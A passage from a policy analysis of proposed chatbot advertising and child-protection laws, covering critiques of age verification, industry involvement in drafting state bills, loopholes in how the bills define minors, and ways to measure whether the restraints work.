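In *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, Maddie Daly of EFF (2026) opposes Markey's bill on privacy grounds, arguing that a law protecting only minors leads companies to collect more data because they have to work out who is a minor. Such a law could also make lawful speech harder to reach. Some of the privacy harm has already happened with ChatGPT, because OpenAI analyses the behaviour of adults and children to guess their ages. A law that gave everyone the same protection would remove the need to guess, but it would cost operators far more in lost advertising.

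Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, thinks legislators are copying rules that failed on social media. Ambrose opposes banning targeted ads, regulating time limits and blaming flattery for children's problems, and warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to comply with. The alternative Ambrose proposes is for parents to mark a child's device once, so that apps could recognise a child without collecting more information. This would answer part of Daly's objection, but it relies on parents to set it up.

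Ambrose wants chatbots to disclose paid content. Disclosure looks like a modest safeguard, because labels barely protected people in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment.

Strict bans also face an economic objection. In the model by Ji and colleagues, a moderate cap on ads sometimes serves consumers better than either a ban or no limit. None of the main bills includes such a cap. To set one, a legislature would first have to decide how to measure the amount of advertising in a conversation, which is harder than counting the minutes of ads in an hour of television.

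### Companies that help to write the rules

Some of the companies that chatbot laws would restrain are helping to draft them. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR in September, reported that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Google has an interest in these rules because it runs both Gemini and one of the world's largest advertising businesses.

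Transformer found bills with very similar wording in six states. The way they define a child could let companies avoid the requirements. In Hawaii, some duties apply only if a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. In Arizona, they apply only to minors who hold an account. A 14-year-old who uses a free chatbot without logging in might get no protection, even if the company could guess their age from questions about homework. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objects to these provisions, for different reasons.

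A bill can be good even if a company helped with it. Google's engineers know more than most state legislators about what a chatbot can detect, and a rule protects people only if operators can follow it. The bill's definitions are a better guide to whose interests it serves. If they cover companion chatbots but exempt general assistants, the operators with the largest advertising businesses can continue as before.

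### Matching restraints to incentives

Each restraint is suited to a different incentive, and the incentive to prolong adults' conversations has the weakest one.

| What the operator gains from | Most promising restraint | Main weakness | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing more ads | Reputation, because users can see ads | Free users put up with a lot | The operator drops profitable ads after complaints |
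| Favouring sponsors in answers | Deception law and EU audits | Small biases are hard to detect | Recommendations don't change when campaigns start |
| Using chats to target ads | EU data protection law | No federal equivalent in the US | The operator uses less personal data in the EU |
| Prolonging conversations | State laws on manipulative design | Mostly limited to children | Children's chats get shorter but remain as useful |
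| Selling chats | FTC orders and proposed bans on sales | Slow enforcement | Fewer chats reach data brokers |

Outsiders would learn little from an operator's own figures for rejected ads, for the same reason they learn little from Google's count of blocked apps. A better measure would be how many bad ads independent researchers find when they repeat the same search every few months. Regular searches like CERT Polska's would show whether Google and Meta were improving, and the EU archive could make similar searches possible for ChatGPT.

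State laws also allow a fairer test of whether regulation works than a national law would, because they take effect in some places and not others. Suppose Washington restricts manipulative design for children and neighbouring Idaho does not. If teenagers' late-night conversations with companion apps become shorter in Washington but not in Idaho, the law is probably the reason. If their length doesn't change in either state, either the companies are ignoring the law or the design features mattered less than legislators thought. The companies already have the records needed to make this comparison, and an attorney general investigating one of the companies could demand its records.
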